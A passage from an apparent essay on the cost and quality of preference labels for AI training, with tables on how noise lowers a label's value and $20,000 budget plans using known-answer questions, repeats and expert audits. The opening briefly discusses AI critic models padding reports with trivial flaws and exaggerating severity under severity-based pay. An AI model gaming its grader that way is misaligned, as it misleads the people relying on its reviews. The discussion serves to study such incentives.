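More recent critics seem to invent fewer problems. Most of the AI reviewers that Zubeldia and colleagues tested rarely raised false alarms on clean papers, and few of the reports that Anthropic's scanner sent to curl were worthless. But neither test compared critics trained with different rewards, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from penalties for false claims rather than more capable models. A developer can find out by training a critic with and without the penalty and running both versions on clean documents.

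Padding with trivial but real flaws is harder to deter, because the grader is right to accept each one. Paying by severity, as curl's bounty did, helps, but it also tempts critics to exaggerate how serious flaws are.

### What poor labels cost later

Bad labels are expensive even when their errors are random, because the buyer needs more labels. For each attention share in the first worked example, the table shows how many comparisons provide as much information as one careful comparison. The last column shows what a label is worth if a careful one is worth $1.50.

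| Attention share | Accuracy | Comparisons needed | Value of one label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 85% | 1 | $1.50 |
| 80% | 78% | 1.6 | $0.96 |
| 50% | 67.5% | 4 | $0.38 |
| 20% | 57% | 25 | $0.06 |

A vendor that sells half-read comparisons at half price is therefore charging about twice what they are worth. Liu and colleagues cite a noise rate of 20% for many preference datasets. By the same arithmetic, developers using such data need almost three times as many comparisons as they would with perfect labels. Some of that noise is honest disagreement, which checking cannot remove.

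Systematic errors do more harm than random ones because collecting more data doesn't average them out. Schroeder and colleagues' annotators labelled 200 excerpts from conversations about vaccination in New York. Without AI help, they found four in which the speaker had based the decision on data. When they could see GPT-4's suggestions, they found 19, which moved data from the rarest personal motive to the joint second most common. A health department planning a campaign from those labels might have put far more effort into publishing statistics than the conversations justified.

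### A plan for $20,000

Suppose a buyer has $20,000 and wants 10,000 preference comparisons. If evaluators earn $30 an hour and take four minutes per comparison, the comparisons would use up the whole budget. The buyer could commission 7,500 instead and spend the other $5,000 on checks, which is safer than asking people to read faster. In the plans below, evaluators earn $22.50 an hour including any bonus, so each judgment costs $1.50 and all 10,000 cost $15,000. An expert verdict costs $4, and 20 evaluators share the work equally.

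| | Clear items | Close calls | High stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different comparisons judged | 10,000 | 10,000 | 3,900 |
| Ordinary judgments | $15,000 | $15,000 | $11,700 |
| Known-answer questions | $2,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Repeated items | $600 | $1,800 | $300 |
| Random expert audits | $2,400 | $1,200 | $2,000 |
| Expert verdicts on disputed items | None | None | $4,000 |
| Total | $20,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |

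In every plan, each evaluator answers 40 known-answer questions, which cost $1,200 in total. Another $800 pays two experts to agree on the answers to a pool of 100 questions. If passing takes 34 correct answers, an evaluator who reads only half the items has about a 5% chance of passing, as long as the questions stay secret and can't be answered from a quick skim.

Expert audits are informative when most items are clear. The $2,400 buys 25 audited items per evaluator and 100 second reviews of disputed items. That is enough to expose most evaluators who read only half their items, and the 500 audited items give the batch's error rate to within about three percentage points. Twenty repeated items per evaluator are a cheap extra check.

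When items are close calls that split opinion 72 to 28, an expert would have to re-check about 600 items per person to catch someone who reads only half of them, but each person delivers only 500. The buyer should therefore halve the audits and use the money to triple the repeats. If careful people change their answer 10% of the time when they see an item again, the buyer can use 60 repeats to nearly always tell a careful evaluator from one who reads half the items, but will miss almost half of those who skip a fifth. The remaining 300 audits can help the buyer spot a shared shortcut, for instance by checking whether the evaluators favour long answers more than the expert does.

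For high-stakes verdicts, such as whether an answer is dangerous, the buyer should cover fewer items and have two evaluators judge each one. If each evaluator is right 85% of the time and their errors are unrelated, they disagree on about a quarter of the items. When an expert who is right 95% of the time settles those disagreements, the final verdicts are right 96.5% of the time, at about $4 an item. An expert alone would be nearly as accurate for the same money, so this plan mainly suits a buyer who can't find enough experts. It requires about 1,000 expert verdicts to settle disagreements and 500 for audits, compared with 3,900 if experts judged everything.

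The audits in the high-stakes plan cover items on which both evaluators agreed, since nobody else would catch a mistake there. If everyone's errors are unrelated, the expert should disagree with about 40 of the 500. A much higher number would suggest that the evaluators share a shortcut. In that case, the buyer should give the work to experts, even if they cover fewer items.

A buyer who spends a quarter of the budget on checks could buy a third more labels by skipping the checks. For training data, where the value of a label rises with the square of the attention share, the checks are worth their cost if they raise that share by about 15%, for example from 70% to 81%. A buyer who has worked with the same careful people for years can probably spend less on checks, and one with a new, anonymous workforce should spend more at first.

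A buyer who needs only an overall figure, such as how often people prefer a new chatbot to the old one, can spend much less than $20,000. An AI judge can score all 10,000 comparisons in both orders for about $200, and 1,000 human judgments at $4 each can correct the overall figure, for a total of about $4,200. If the AI and people disagree on 9% of items, the margin of error is about two percentage points. The same precision from people alone would take about 2,000 judgments and cost about $8,000. For a question about public taste, the human judgments should come from a cross-section of the public, who will usually charge less than experts.
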